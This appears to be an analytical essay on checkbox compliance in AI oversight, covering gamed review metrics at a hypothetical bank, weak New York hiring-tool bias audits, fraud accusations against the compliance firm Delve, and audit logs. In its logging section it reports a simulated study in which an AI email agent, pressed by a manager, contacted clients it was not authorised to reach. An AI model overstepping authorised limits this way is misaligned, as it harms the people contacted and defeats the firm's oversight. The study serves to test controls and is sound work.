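In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) applied Edelman's theory to privacy law. He interviewed privacy staff, engineers and software vendors, surveyed some of them, and attended industry conferences and product demonstrations. He concluded that audits, training and paper trails often replaced real protection for consumers.

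Waldman also reports, in ProMarket's *When we outsource privacy compliance we may undermine privacy protection*, that almost 72% of vendors had at some point marketed their products as achieving general compliance with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Most of the products covered at most two or three of its many requirements. One company with 13 employees, none of them lawyers, claimed that its software made it easy to comply with any law about data.

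This research is good evidence of how vendors and staff interpret the law, but it does not measure how much privacy consumers lost as a result. Other specialists are less pessimistic. A critic quoted in Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019) calls it "a false conclusion" that privacy assessments are not working. The interviewer in TeachPrivacy's *Ari Waldman Interview* accepts many of Waldman's points but thinks companies' privacy programmes are generally good.

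Some of Bamberger's later work is also more encouraging. As Waldman acknowledges, Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers who treated the law as a minimum and felt responsible for their customers' data. Bamberger and Mulligan chose recognised leaders in the field, so these officers may not be typical. But the interviews show that a company can have compliance staff and paperwork and still care about the purpose of the law.

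A similar market already exists for the AI Act. Tao and colleagues found that online compliance checkers failed to validate users' answers and could give inconsistent results, and warned that the checkers could create a false sense of compliance. Several providers of the free checkers advertise paid services, such as legal advice or compliance software.

### A 60-second minimum and a 5% quota

Evidence tools can also make the records less reliable, because people change their behaviour to get good numbers. If the bank's dashboard flags every review shorter than 60 seconds and a manager tells the reviewer to avoid flags, the reviewer might keep each case open for at least 60 seconds without examining it more carefully.

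The reviewer has 30 hours for 1,000 applications. Before the new rule, the reviewer spent 30 seconds on each of the 800 simple applications, which left seven minutes for each of the 200 difficult ones. Under the new rule, the reviewer still finishes a simple application in 30 seconds but then leaves the screen idle for another 30, so only five minutes remain for each difficult one.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
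|---|---|---|
| Time on each simple case | 30 seconds | 60 seconds, half of it idle |
| Time on each difficult case | 7 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Median logged review time | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Reviews flagged as too short | 800 | 0 |

The dashboard shows a clear improvement, although difficult applications get less attention. A reviewer could save time by opening the next file in another window while the first one waits, but the log would then overstate how long each review took.

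A required override rate can do more damage, because it can add wrong decisions even when it matches the tool's error rate. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the reviewer has caught 35 of them without overriding any right ones, leaving 15 wrong decisions. If the bank requires an override rate of 5%, the reviewer is 15 overrides short and might choose 15 more recommendations to override arbitrarily. Nearly all of those would be right, so the number of wrong decisions would roughly double, from 15 to 30.

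The quota also makes the override rate useless as a warning. Once reviewers know the expected rate, they may all report about 5%, whether or not they read the applications.

The bank example is hypothetical, but real targets have had similar effects. Under Robodebt, targets for the number of debt notices led staff to pass notices on without proper review. The bank can reduce the problem by not using review times and override rates in bonuses or performance reviews.

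### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent "bias audit" every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audits measure the tools' effects on different groups, not human oversight, but they show how an employer can satisfy a rule by publishing a document that does not resolve the concern behind the rule.

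The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.9. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

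Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits in 44 published reports. Of these audits, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, let *n* be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, *s* the number of them selected, and *x* the number of applicants whose group is unknown. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its selection rate would be between:

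*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

Suppose the tool in the example also assessed 40 people whose sex was unknown. If they were all women, the women's selection rate could be from 45/140 to 85/140, or 32% to 61%. The impact ratio would then be between 0.64 and 1.21, so there could be a serious disparity despite the published ratio of 0.9.

When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the real audits that gave enough information, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants probably did not all come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share fell to 28%.

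Some audits contained little information about real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports used it. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Audits can also pool data from several employers, so readers often could not tell how much came from the employer that published the report.

Companies drew confident conclusions despite these weaknesses. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" even when the sex or race of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. Yet 53% of all the audits included at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

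Many employers may have published no audits. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. *Null Compliance* (2024), an earlier study, found only 13 different audit reports. A missing audit does not prove a violation, because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools.

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it exclusively, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement or other factors. An employer can therefore argue that it needs no audit because its recruiters give the score less weight than another criterion. A log full of human approvals would seem to support that argument, even if the recruiters nearly always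 followed the score.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the city's enforcement "ineffective". The responsible city department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DLA Piper reports that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

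The department's inspectors had thus accepted documents that a closer reader would have challenged, much as Edelman's theory predicts. A simpler possible explanation is that an inspector without technical help might not know what a flawed bias audit looks like. Timko and Schmidt, whose employer, DCI Consulting, produces bias audits, also describe inadequate reviews in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* and add that the department's documentation was incomplete.

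### The accusations against Delve

In New York the documents were often weak, but a compliance company has been accused of making documents up. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sold software that was supposed to speed up certifications such as SOC 2, an independent report on a company's security controls. In March 2026, an anonymous author who claimed to be a former client accused the company of fraud.

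DeepDelver's *Delve* alleges that the company Delve gave customers fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that never happened. It also alleges that Delve wrote nearly identical reports for all its clients and that the supposedly independent auditors simply approved them. Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports that Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Several clients have said they are moving to competitors. Y Combinator, which had invested in Delve, removed the company from its directory, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

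News coverage and departing clients do not prove the accusations. Identical wording is weak evidence either way, because auditors use templates. A better test would be to pick one board meeting from a customer's file and ask the directors whether it took place, or to check the creation date of the minutes.

If the accusations are true, Delve's customers may suffer as well. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that relied on flawed certifications may be liable themselves. To avoid this, a customer would have to check the evidence behind the certificate, which is the work it was paying Delve and the auditors to do.

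The case is only partly relevant to runtime logs, because a month of lending decisions would be harder to fabricate than meeting minutes, which take little time to type. The log entries would have to match the letters, the staff rota and any fingerprints the bank had already sent to an outside auditor.

### The case for automatic records

Without records, nobody can check a review. Gerchick and colleagues could expose New York's weak audits only because employers had to publish them. Researchers needed stored data to recalculate Allegheny County's risk scores and find that call workers resisted the wrong ones. If a bank logged nothing, a refused applicant could not show that the reviewer had confirmed the refusal before opening the file.

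Automatic collection also takes almost none of the reviewer's time. If the bank's reviewer instead spent a minute writing a note on each of the 1,000 cases, the notes would take nearly 17 of the 30 hours available for reviewing. Logs are harder to embellish than paperwork written just before an inspection.

Small firms have the most to gain. Even Waldman accepts that outside vendors can do things that start-ups cannot do themselves. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) examined what a small firm could show a regulator about its AI agent. It simulated a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, a part-time compliance consultant and 415 invented contacts. The agent's job was to email quarterly results to existing clients who were classed as professional investors and had agreed to receive marketing. In the main version, only 14 contacts qualified.

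A simulated manager then complained six times that the agent had reached too few people, but never told it to ignore the rules. When the agent's instructions stated who was eligible, it contacted ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs (the paper's summary gives 2). When the instructions mentioned only "client communications and quarterly reporting", it did so in 13 of 15 runs and emailed up to 220 people.

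Voroshilov next added four controls to the agent that had vague instructions: a stated purpose, limits on which contacts it could retrieve, a check before each email, and a log comparing what the firm had authorised with what the agent did. With all four in place, the agent contacted no ineligible people in 15 runs.

According to Voroshilov, the log had no effect on any outcome measure, as one would expect, because it only recorded the agent's actions and could not block them. But the experiment did not isolate the log's effect, since every version with any controls included the log and no version had the log alone. The paper's claim that each of the four controls was sufficient by itself therefore cannot apply to the log.

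The log was useful as evidence because it recorded the searches the agent used to choose recipients. The problem was who received the emails. Each email looked fine, with correct figures and a suitable closing, so a compliance officer who approved them one by one would have found nothing wrong. In all 15 runs with six complaints and clear instructions, the agent made at least one search that dropped an eligibility rule, although it usually decided not to email the extra people. A firm that kept only its sent emails could not show a regulator the risky searches or the times the agent chose not to act on them.

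The results call for caution because the firm and the manager's messages were invented, Voroshilov alone judged what counted as a violation, and he has a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The study also tested the four controls with only one AI model. But whatever the exact rates, a log can preserve facts that a person approving the final output never sees, though it does not prevent the violation.

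### Reporting what nobody has measured

Abolishing the logs would therefore be a poor response to checkbox compliance. A better one is to change what the tools report. The simplest change is to show "not assessed" wherever nobody has tested the quality of oversight. The bank's dashboard might read:

- Reviewer's account and authority: recorded
- Lending policy in force: recorded
- Share of the tool's errors that the reviewer catches: not assessed

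New York's law requires bias audits to include the number of applicants left out because their sex or race was unknown. This disclosure let Gerchick and colleagues calculate how far the published ratios could be wrong, but an auditor still wrote "passed" above the same data.

A missing result must also look different from a good one. Voroshilov reports that a summary table of results at first omitted one type of violation, so a violation that occurred in 17 of 20 runs appeared as a row of zeros. A manager reading it would have concluded that the agent was behaving perfectly.

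Tools could also stop combining results into a single total. Local Law 144 requires separate figures for each group, so researchers could see low ratios in audits that sounded reassuring. DEMM's maturity scale, which uses the lowest grade instead of the average, is another partial attempt. But busy managers want one number and may calculate their own average if the tool does not provide one.

Vendors could publish their overclaim rates, so that buyers know how often a tool calls incomplete evidence sufficient. Solozobov has done this with invented records. For real documents, the Comptroller's review allows a rough estimate of the rate for a human inspector. If the 17 potential problems came from 17 different companies, including the one the city had caught, the city wrongly cleared 16 of 32 companies, or 50%. The rate could be lower if some companies had several problems. A vendor could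 make its tool look good by testing it on records with obvious gaps, so an outside laboratory should choose the test records and keep them secret.

### Surprise checks and penalties

Even with better labels, the bank is still describing its own records. A regulator could instead arrive unannounced, draw 100 cases at random from the complete list, and have independent credit officers decide them again. With two weeks' notice, the bank could fill gaps in its files or ask the reviewer to be more careful for a while.

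Airports already use surprise tests, and the Comptroller used them to check New York's complaints system. Auditors called the city's hotline about automated hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the responsible department. A review of the written complaints procedure would probably have missed this. The city has since agreed to route complaints better and, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their hiring tools. A demonstration is a better check than reading a summary on a website, although employers can prepare for it.

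Inspectors also need the original records. Gerchick and colleagues saved permanent copies of bias audits after noticing that employers and auditors were replacing old audits with new ones at the same web address. They recommend that laws require companies to keep earlier versions available and send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them in one place.

Penalties are the least tested remedy. New York can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day, but only for missing audits, summaries and notices. An employer that meets those requirements faces no fine under this law even if its tool has a very poor impact ratio, although other discrimination laws still apply.

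Employment law offers some evidence that accountability for results works better. Research cited by Krieger and colleagues found that employers increased the number of women and minority managers when the government held them to specific goals they had agreed to. Diversity training and diversity evaluations, which lacked that accountability, did little.

A regulator could apply this to the bank by basing fines on the share of wrong decisions found in a blind second review. The regulator would have to count unfair refusals as well as bad loans, or the bank could avoid fines by refusing more people. Fines should be much lower for mistakes that the bank finds, reports and corrects itself, because otherwise the bank would have a reason to stop looking for them. No regulator can try this under the AI Act's rules for lending tools before December 2027.
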